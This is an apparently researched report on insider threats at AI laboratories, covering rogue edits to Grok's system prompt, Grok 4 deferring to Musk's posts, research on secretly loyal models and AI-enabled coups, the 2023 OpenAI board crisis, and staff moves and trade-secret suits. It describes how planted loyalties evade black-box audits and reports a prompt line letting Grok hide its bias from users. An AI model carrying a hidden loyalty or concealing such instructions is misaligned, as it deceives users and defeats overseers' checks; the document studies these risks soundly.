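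Someone with hundreds of audio recordings once had to listen to them all or find a typist they trusted. Software can now transcribe them and pick out the relevant parts, so it makes more sense to record everything and decide later what is useful.

Alfozan had no right to attend meetings in that room, so if he hid the recorder, he could do it because he was able to walk around the building. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, but that rule evidently did not keep other people out. Cleaners, repair staff and visitors could have some of the same access, and a laboratory that vets only the people who know its secrets would overlook them.

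Staff found the first recorder behind the television, and OpenAI has not publicly explained why anyone looked there. The company says its AI models then helped it understand the device and identify who had planted it. Most of the evidence against Alfozan comes from cameras, chatbot records and the search of his bag, which investigators could use only after the first recorder was found.

OpenAI had not told Gioino whether Alfozan's questions to the internal assistant had triggered an alert. Employees ask where to hold a meeting all the time, so an alert for such questions would mostly flag people trying to book a room, for the same reason that polygraph screening mostly fails loyal staff. A lock on the door and regular searches behind the furniture would probably have been more useful. If Alfozan's recordings do cover the whole of September, he had been listening for about four weeks before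 anyone found a device.

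## Unauthorised changes to xAI's Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says that twice in 2025 someone edited the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. This is tampering, whereas Fuchs, Khan, Snowden and Ding all took secrets out of an organisation.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer puts ahead of the user's messages to direct a chatbot's answers. Editing it requires only a text editor, whereas changing a model's behaviour by training requires computers, data and time. Once the new version is live, it applies to every conversation. The edit does not change the model's weights, so restoring the old text undoes it. xAI has prompts for its chat assistant and for the Grok bot on X, Musk's social network, and an edit to the bot's prompt affects everyone who uses the bot.

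### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released its Grok 3 model on 17 February 2025. Within a week a user known as "Wyatt Walls" posted screenshots of an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", VentureBeat reported. According to The Decoder (2025), the line was among Grok's search instructions. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed on 23 February that it was real and said the company had removed it as soon as users pointed it out.

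Babuschkin said an employee had thought the change would help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He added that the employee came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

The instruction's existence is well established, because users found it before xAI said anything. Babuschkin is the only source for who wrote it and why. His story is believable, since a new employee might well want to protect the boss's reputation. But it is odd that he blamed culture, because by his own account one person could rewrite the instructions for a public product without anyone else checking, and a long-serving employee could presumably have done the same.

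### May 2025: "white genocide"

According to xAI, someone changed Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. President Trump and others have alleged such a genocide, and the South African government strongly denies it. Newsday (2025) describes exchanges about video games, baseball and HBO Max that veered into alleged violence against white farmers. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", and Grok replied about white genocide.

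A chatbot's replies usually vary, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had written the answer into its instructions. She also thought that whoever did it had made a mistake that caused the subject to come up far more often than intended. If she is right, a more careful edit that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

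By Thursday the replies seemed to have stopped, and many had disappeared from X. Late that day, nearly two days after the change, xAI published an explanation blaming an "unauthorized modification" that had violated its internal policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". In a code review, another engineer checks a change before it goes live.

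CNN reported that xAI had blamed an unidentified "rogue employee". Gizmodo noted that xAI's statement strongly suggested an insider was responsible, without quite saying that an employee had made the change. Before xAI released the statement, Fortune (2025) asked the company who had the authority to give Grok such an instruction and got no immediate reply.

Anyone on X could see Grok's replies, but the time of the edit, the lack of permission and the bypassed review are known only from xAI's statement. Some people suspected Musk because he often posted about the same subject, but his opinions are not evidence that he ordered the change. An employee who shared them or wanted to please him could have acted alone.

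xAI's two explanations also fit together awkwardly. In February an employee had reportedly changed the prompt without asking anyone, and in May the company said it had an existing review process. Perhaps xAI introduced the review in between. If it already had one in February, it had known for 11 weeks that a single employee could get round it.

### What became of the promised fixes

xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing a prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions a third measure, a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss.

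xAI published Grok's system prompts that week. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* names xAI and Anthropic as among the few major AI companies to have done so. But the published record soon proved incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed several lines in the prompt, including one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended automating the updates.

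So within two months of promising to publish all changes, xAI had failed to publish at least one important one. Its other two promises are harder to check. xAI says it noticed the July posts on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. This is some evidence of monitoring, but again it comes only from the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether one employee can still change a prompt alone.

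A published prompt is useful only if it matches the one in use. The February screenshots came from Grok itself, so they were a better check on the prompt in use than a file xAI had chosen to post. Babuschkin had written that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them, but by July his post was no longer up.

Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, doubted that the prompt fully explained the July posts, because small prompt edits do not make other companies' models express Nazi views. If he was right, part of the cause lay in how xAI had trained Grok, and publishing every prompt would not have revealed it.

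### Loyalties hidden in a model's training

Grok 4, which xAI released that same month, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then looked for what Musk or the company had said to align itself with them. The company added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. Users could catch this behaviour because Grok displayed its searches. If training had built a preference for Musk's views into the weights, users would have seen no search, and xAI could not have removed the preference by deleting a line of text.

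In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use "principal" to mean whoever a secretly loyal model serves, which could be a government, a company executive or anyone else with enough power. "Loyalty" describes the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that it feels anything. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, their summary of the work, counts a loyalty as secret only if someone caused it intentionally and did not disclose it. The summary uses Grok 4 as an illustration, but Grok 4 does not meet that definition if xAI's explanation is true.

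The summary distinguishes loyalties by how often they operate and how much freedom the model has. A model with a narrow loyalty might produce a single fixed output when it meets a particular password, while one with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own way to help the principal. IAPS considers simple political bias the least worrying kind of tampering because ordinary tests find it fairly easily. It thought that models at the time lacked the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme for someone, but might soon acquire both.

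The main argument for taking this seriously comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. People who seize power have always needed helpers, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. The paper argues that advanced AI could replace these helpers, which would let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country.

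"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three things that would make a coup using AI more likely. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them, someone could build in loyalties that others cannot detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Secrecy would make a coup easier because an army would presumably reject software that openly obeyed a company's boss, but might install software that seemed to obey its officers. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to them.

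This argument depends on governments giving AI systems real power. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that models already serve military personnel on classified networks and support targeting. That is still far from commanding troops. Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote the IAPS report, thinks the danger could become catastrophic sooner, when AI can automate AI research. A loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to later generations while behaving well, he argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026). He considers superhuman AI persuasion a more speculative route to catastrophe and control of robots a slower one.

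### Could anyone do it, and would anyone notice?

A planted loyalty might not turn out as the attacker intended. Banerjee gives the example of someone training a model to favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which would expose the plot. Similarly, models that researchers trained to write insecure code went on to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. Banerjee nevertheless doubts that this will stop an attacker for long, because the planted loyalties in recent experiments stayed within their intended limits.

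Later training might also remove the loyalty, and companies keep updating their models after release. Banerjee expects the work to be too hard for a lone researcher without a lot of help from AI. Getting that help would leave evidence, because the researcher would have to give an AI system instructions in fairly plain language. A laboratory could therefore monitor its staff's requests, which should be easier than judging the behaviour of a very capable model. Investigators in the OpenAI recorder case relied partly on chatbot records. But this only works if the laboratory keeps such records, and Anthropic was not logging the employee whose AI agents deleted other people's jobs.

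Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires goals that nobody intended. A secret loyalty must benefit someone, and he counts only about 25 high-priority suspects, or 500 to 2,000 counting every technical insider. Testers could check the model for loyalty to each of them. Customers could also compare models from different companies, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted them all. But he thinks one company will probably pull far ahead, leaving no comparable model to check its model against.

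In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box tests mostly missed a loyalty they had planted, while screening the training data exposed it. Telling the testers whose interests the model served improved detection, but the rate remained low, which suggests that checking a list of possible beneficiaries one by one could still miss a loyalty. Their models were small and the loyalty was narrow. A broader one might be easier to catch because it would show up more often. For now, the better check requires access to the training data, which normally only the developer has.

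### When the chief executive gives the order

xAI's promised review would stop an employee from changing Grok's prompt alone. It would not stop a change that the company's leadership wanted, because that change would be authorised. A second person's approval would add little if that person worked for whoever gave the order, as Peter Williams's engineers did at Trenchant.

In July 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had given Grok new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, adding that it did not need to tell the user this. The February instruction had also told Grok which sources to distrust, but this time xAI did not blame an employee. There is no public evidence that Musk personally ordered the change.

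Companies have to decide how their models behave, and a chief executive who openly gives a chatbot a political slant is doing what newspaper owners have long done. Customers who dislike it can leave. Kwon and colleagues accept that market pressure and public scrutiny may be enough to deal with open loyalties. During the May incident, the investor Paul Graham wrote that it would be "really bad" if the people controlling widely used AIs "editorialized on the fly". His worry applies to authorised edits as much as to rogue ones, and is much more serious if users don't know about the edits.

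The usual idea of an insider threat fits this situation badly because it involves harm to the insider's own organisation, as in INSA's definition of sabotage. A chief executive who secretly made a model loyal to himself might make the company richer, and the victims would be its users or the public.

Banerjee is most worried about company leaders and states. Senior executives can reach the training systems, use versions of a model without its normal refusals and get round security rules. They can also weaken several of the defences he describes, because the staff who screen training data and read chat logs report to them. An ordinary researcher caught planting a loyalty in a model would lose their job and perhaps face prosecution, but a founder who controls the company may be almost impossible to dismiss. Comparison with rival companies' models and tests by outsiders would still be possible,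 but these mostly failed in Lamerton and Roger's experiment.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that companies check every request for access to the training process, including requests from executives. It also recommends that governments buy models from several companies and get their testing tools from someone other than the developer. An access rule can bind a chief executive only if someone else has the power to keep it in force, such as an independent board, a regulator or a large customer. That oversight would slow executives down when they need to act fast. Whoever removed the May prompt did so within a day or so, and waiting for a regulator would have left it in place longer.

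A chief executive would probably still need engineers to carry out the plan and keep quiet about it. Any of them could refuse, or warn the board or the public, just as soldiers can refuse to join a coup. As AI takes over more of a laboratory's research, fewer people will be able to refuse or give warning.

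## How much depends on small teams: OpenAI in 2023 and the recruiting since

Engineers can stop a chief executive by refusing an order, and in November 2023 OpenAI's staff used the same power to overrule the board. The directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and within three days nearly every employee had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Leaving would have been lawful side-switching, but the threat alone brought Altman back. Since then, laboratories have paid heavily to hire much smaller groups from each other, presumably because they think a few people can bring a good deal of a rival's ability with them.

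### The dismissal and the letter

OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. On 17 November four of its six directors voted to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". One of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had compiled a report for the others. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in support of Altman the same day, and three senior researchers followed him.

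Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and built its supercomputers. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that by 18 November Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for the people who left OpenAI. Two days later he announced that Altman and Brockman would run a research group at Microsoft.

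OpenAI's staff then circulated a letter demanding that the directors resign. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes the letter's central threat, that the signatories "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. In the end, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

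### Why the board gave way

The directors had the legal authority to choose the chief executive. If the staff had all left, the board would still have had OpenAI's name, contracts and model weights. ChatGPT might have kept running for a while with enough people to maintain it, but the board would have had almost nobody to train the next model.

A threat to resign is usually weak because anyone who carries it out risks being left without a job. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, testified in 2026 that the offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to sell products built on OpenAI's technology, so people who moved there could probably have resumed much of their work, whereas a new start-up would have had to find its own computers and begin again.

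Nadella testified that he made the offer because he did not want recruiters to lure the staff away. Courthouse News reports that he also hoped to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or xAI.

A planned share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) reported that investors had offered to buy their shares at an $86 billion valuation. The money had not arrived, and she thought the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. She also understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the staff's letter. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put the sale at up to $1 billion, or conceivably more. Divided equally among 770 people, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each, although the actual amounts were surely very unequal and some sellers were outside investors.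 The sale went ahead after Altman's return, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* reported its completion in February 2024.

But the share sale did not give anyone a reason to go to Microsoft. A mass departure would have made OpenAI's shares nearly worthless, so most employees presumably hoped they would not have to carry out their threat. Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay, which would have softened the loss.

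Some people who signed the letter did not want to work at Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for more powerful AI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would end up there, and she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety. The 97% figure therefore overstates how many people were personally loyal to Altman. Nobody knows how many would have left, and the directors had to decide without knowing. Sutskever called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, and testified that he cast it because he thought the instability would destroy OpenAI.

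No single employee could have forced this result, because the board could have replaced any one of the 745, and perhaps any twenty. It could not have replaced nearly all of them in a week. OpenAI has since grown to about 4,500 people, who would find it harder to organise in a weekend.

### Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines

Much smaller groups have left OpenAI and built rivals. In 2021 Dario Amodei, its former vice-president of research, founded Anthropic with a group of colleagues. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, then the largest language model, had 31 authors. Six of them, including the first author, Tom Brown, co-founded Anthropic. By December 2021 Anthropic was publishing research on a model with 52 billion parameters, just under a third of GPT-3's size.

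The founders brought tacit knowledge of how to train large models, which they could use without taking files, but they also needed money and computers. OpenAI recovered well enough to release ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. The founders' departure created a strong competitor without crippling OpenAI, much as TSMC kept its lead after Liang Mong-song went to Samsung.

In the summer of 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. An internal memo that summer listed 11 other recruits, seven of whom had come from OpenAI. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became the laboratory's chief scientist. Wired reported in August that two researchers had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta.

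Thinking Machines Lab had more trouble keeping its people. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started it in early 2025, and investors soon valued it at $12 billion. In October one of its co-founders, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta. In January 2026 two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI, as did a researcher, Sam Schoenholz. Losing three co-founders in about three months must have hurt a company whose main asset was its staff. Large laboratories have hundreds of other people who can take over the work when someone leaves.

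### Reported offers and confirmed pay

The most famous figure in this recruiting contest came from Altman, whose company competes with Meta for staff. He said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few people in senior roles had received offers of that size. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta, publicly denied that the three had received such bonuses.

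Newspapers reported larger offers to individuals. According to The New York Times, Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Tulloch had turned down a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, but Meta called that description inaccurate. Such totals usually depend on the person staying for years and on the company's share price, so they are not directly comparable to a salary.

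There is better evidence of what employees have made from shares. Barchart reports that current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of stock in 2025, at a $500 billion valuation. That was only about two-thirds of the $10.3 billion that OpenAI had allowed them to sell, perhaps because many expected the price to rise. Unsold shares do not by themselves prevent anyone from leaving, but shares that employees receive only if they stay are a strong incentive, which is why chipmakers and laboratories use retention grants.

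Large pay packages show what companies believe a few researchers are worth, and the companies may be wrong. More than a year after its recruiting drive, Meta had not overtaken the laboratories it recruited from.

### Researchers who moved to China

Some researchers have moved from American laboratories to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Later that year Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and made him its chief AI scientist. Tencent denied reports that it had paid him up to 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

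As far as is publicly known, both moves were lawful changes of employer. They could still transfer useful experience. Someone who has managed large training runs would be particularly valuable to a company with too few chips to repeat many failed runs. But Chinese laboratories do not depend on such recruits. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had some experience in the United States.

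China has also tried to stop knowledge from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, apparently as guidance rather than a formal ban, and partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Such limits make it harder for a foreign company or intelligence service to recruit someone at a conference. They also make the work less attractive and would prevent a Chinese researcher from going abroad to reveal a dangerous project, as Vladimir Pasechnik did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

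### California and the engineer's next job

California, where most of the large American laboratories are based, does not enforce non-compete agreements, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. An engineer can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic immediately. A Californian employer could not expect an order like the one in Taiwan, where judges barred Liang from Samsung for more than a year even though his non-compete period had ended. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain on full pay for up to a year before they could join a competitor.

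California's courts also reject the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which courts elsewhere use to stop an employee from taking a job so similar to the old one that they would inevitably use the former employer's secrets. An employer in California must show that the defendant actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. The judges reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary confidentiality agreement into a non-compete.

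The rule makes it easy for a rival to acquire tacit knowledge. It also lets researchers who distrust their employer leave and keep working in the field. Under a strict two-year non-compete, Anthropic's founders could not have started their company until about 2023.

### xAI sues an engineer and then OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of fraud, breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets and unlawfully accessing computer data. According to xAI's account in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), Li sold about $7 million of the company's shares and resigned three days later. xAI says he then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to conceal it.

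According to xAI, Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. OpenAI had offered him a job on 28 July, and he had accepted. The FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and officials told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. He then refused to answer many of xAI's questions, invoking his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

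On 2 September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of any confidential material he held. OpenAI withdrew its offer, so he never started work there.

Later that month xAI sued OpenAI too, alleging a campaign to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. Eight people had left xAI for OpenAI or accepted offers there around the same time. xAI claimed that several had dealt with the same recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code before he moved. OpenAI replied that Fraiture had deleted the material before joining.

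Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". The temporary order against Li had made xAI's second case harder, because keeping him out of OpenAI protected xAI's code but also removed the most obvious way OpenAI might have used it.

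On 15 June Lin dismissed the revised suit and did not allow another attempt. The South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports Lin's ruling that asking a new recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Her decision did not settle whether Li stole anything, because xAI's case against him is separate.

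If the suit had continued, xAI would have needed to prove that its code had affected OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden compares this with a 2019 case between two self-driving car companies, WeRide and AllRide. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a WeRide employee left. An expert said independent development in that time was impossible, and the judge accepted this as evidence of copying. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof, which helped WeRide's case. Outsiders have much less to examine in a language model, and even its developers often cannot trace an ability to a particular piece of code or training data.

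### OpenAI and Apple accuse each other

In a second dispute, Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former Apple employees had taken its hardware secrets to OpenAI. Apple named Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, as one of them. OpenAI disputes the allegations. The case concerns hardware, so it has little to do with model weights or training methods.

On 14 October OpenAI made a similar accusation against a former employee who had returned to Apple. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the unnamed employee came from Apple, stayed for six months and sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some of them just after midnight on 2 June, his last day. OpenAI also says he presented its product plans to senior people at Apple. According to *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee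 Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (Tech Times UK, 2026), the files included images of the device, supplier information and reports on how to coat and seal its parts.

Apple denies the claims. Its lawyers wrote that it had found no OpenAI files on its servers, and that the phone numbers OpenAI had identified did not match the employee's work number. Neither point rules out a copy on a personal device. OpenAI's evidence that Apple benefited is also weak. OpenAI cited HomeView, a smart display Apple launched the day before the filing, but a product on sale in October must have been largely designed before June.

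No court has found that Apple misused OpenAI's secrets, and OpenAI has not yet made a formal counterclaim. In Apple's suit against OpenAI, OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, after Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. Specialists will copy the devices of 14 employees who may hold Apple data. The trial will probably begin in October 2027, more than a year after the alleged transfers.

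### How many people know a method

A laboratory's total headcount is a poor guide to how many people a rival would need to recruit. For example, OpenAI credited 21 "foundational contributors" to its o1 model, at the head of a much longer list. The model, released in September 2024, was the first widely available "reasoning model", a type that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding chains of reasoning that led to good answers.

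Sutskever, one of the 21, had left OpenAI before the release. By the end of the following summer, five others had gone to Meta: Zhao, Trapit Bansal, Hongyu Ren, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung. OpenAI had lost more than a quarter of the group within about a year but kept producing strong reasoning models. By then many colleagues had learned the method, and OpenAI still had the code and training records.

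Author lists are a rough measure of dependence on small teams. The GPT-3 paper listed 31 authors, OpenAI's GPT-4 report credited more than 250 people, and Google's Gemini 2.5 report credited more than 3,000. Such lists include people who cleaned data, ran computers or tested the product, and large companies may add names generously. DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, R1, separated 18 core contributors from roughly ten times as many others. Even that distinction doesn't show whether three of the 18 could have rebuilt the model elsewhere.

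SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At those rates, about 18% of a group of recruits leaves OpenAI each year, and about 11% leaves Anthropic. The laboratories kept advancing despite this turnover, so it is unlikely that every departure disabled a project. But the averages don't separate chief scientists from administrative staff such as recruiters, and the data mostly describe people hired before the bidding for staff in 2025.

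Rivals also reproduced reasoning models without hiring the team behind o1, although OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from learning from it. DeepSeek released a preview of its own model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1 appeared, and Google followed in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

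There was probably no theft in those ten weeks, though a court applying the WeRide reasoning might suspect it. Several laboratories had been working on similar ideas, and OpenAI's announcement confirmed that the approach was worth pursuing. OpenAI had said publicly that o1 learned through reinforcement learning and improved when it had longer to think, which was a valuable hint even without the code.

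But secrecy had protected the method for longer than ten weeks. Press reports of an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* appeared in November 2023, during the crisis over Altman. If a member of that team had moved to a capable rival then, they might have saved it many months, possibly close to the year or two that atomic spies saved the Soviet Union. By February 2025 the same person would have had much less to offer, because anyone could read DeepSeek's paper and researchers at Berkeley had reproduced a small version of the method on a number puzzle for about $30 of computing.

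This suggests that a laboratory depends most on a small team in the months after a first success, before the result is published or a rival rediscovers it. Later recruiters can still hire people with good judgement about what to try next, and that may be what Meta was paying for. Investors also pay for such judgement. In April 2025 they reportedly valued Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, at $32 billion, when it had about 20 employees and no product.

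### Alignment specialists

A laboratory can depend even more on a few people for alignment, because far fewer people work on it. In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI much more capable than humans, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, co-led it. Sutskever later testified that the team was doing the most important work for the long term.

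Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over responsibility for alignment research, went to Anthropic that August, which meant OpenAI had lost three leaders of its alignment work in about three months. Later that year it closed a separate team that was preparing for more powerful AI. Campbell testified that about half of her colleagues on that team left the company rather than take another job there. Some staff who left also criticised OpenAI publicly.

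The team's best-known paper, on "weak-to-strong generalisation", examined whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. The researchers had a small model label examples and trained a much larger one on those imperfect labels. The larger model often did better than the small one, though it did worse than when trained on correct labels. At least half of the paper's 12 authors had left OpenAI by the end of 2024. Three of them, including Leike, moved to Anthropic.

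Departures like these probably hurt OpenAI more than they hurt the field. The team had already published the paper and its code, so other laboratories could build on the work. The researchers who moved to Anthropic also continued to study similar problems. If they had retired instead, the field would have lost more of their tacit knowledge.

Publication has spread alignment methods widely before. Six people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced modern reinforcement learning from human preferences, and within about six years every leading laboratory was using some version of it. If a company would have built a model anyway, learning such a method from a rival's paper or former employee probably reduces risk.

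Such transfers may not all be harmless. Training on human preferences also made chatbots far more useful, which helped start the commercial race that worries many alignment researchers. A laboratory can publish its methods while keeping the weaknesses of its monitoring secret, but an employee who leaves often takes knowledge of both.

Laboratories do not regularly publish how many people work on alignment, and job titles differ, so current staffing is hard to establish. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worldwide were working full-time on technical AI safety, many of them outside the large laboratories. The number has probably grown since, but it was far smaller than OpenAI's present workforce. A company with a few dozen such people could lose much of its ability to judge its own models if ten of them left together, even if its products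 kept improving.

### Whether AI agents make people replaceable

AI agents now do part of the work that made researchers hard to replace. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

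The monitoring figure matters especially for tacit knowledge, such as an engineer's feel for a failing training run. If an agent can do the same job, a laboratory can make thousands of copies and worry less about the engineer resigning. Agents also leave records of what they tried, so knowledge that used to exist only in someone's head becomes text on the company's computers. This makes it easier to keep when people leave, but also easier to steal.

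OpenAI's figures do not yet show that it could manage without its researchers. Agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. If a project needed four such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would finish it unaided only about 4% of the time. Staff also chose which tasks to hand over, and someone still had to recognise wrong results. But the success rate doubled in seven months, and the real improvement was greater if people handed over harder work as they came to trust the agents, which they may have done.

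The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. With that much help, one person can test ideas that once needed a team, so each remaining researcher may become more important even as routine work becomes less important. If 50 people directing agents replaced 500 people working without them, each departure would remove 2% of the human staff instead of 0.2%.

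A dishonest researcher would get the same help, and could have agents explain stolen code. But the agents run on the laboratory's computers, so a researcher who moves to a rival has to leave them behind, and the rival's agents may be worse.

In 2023, OpenAI's directors gave way because they could not run the company without its staff. A future board with capable AI agents could keep the company running for longer after a mass resignation, provided that a few people who knew how to direct the agents stayed.

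## Leaks and warnings by OpenAI staff

OpenAI's employees were able to overrule its board in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once. An employee whose concern most colleagues don't share lacks that power and has to persuade someone else to act. In 2024 and 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers over how they had handled confidential information. The researchers disputed its reasons, and colleagues who stayed had to work out what they could still safely say.

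### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

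In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. He said that he sent it to a couple of board members after a major security incident, and that the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. When OpenAI later fired him, he said, someone told him that the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* and argues that, if it is true, OpenAI punished a whistleblower.

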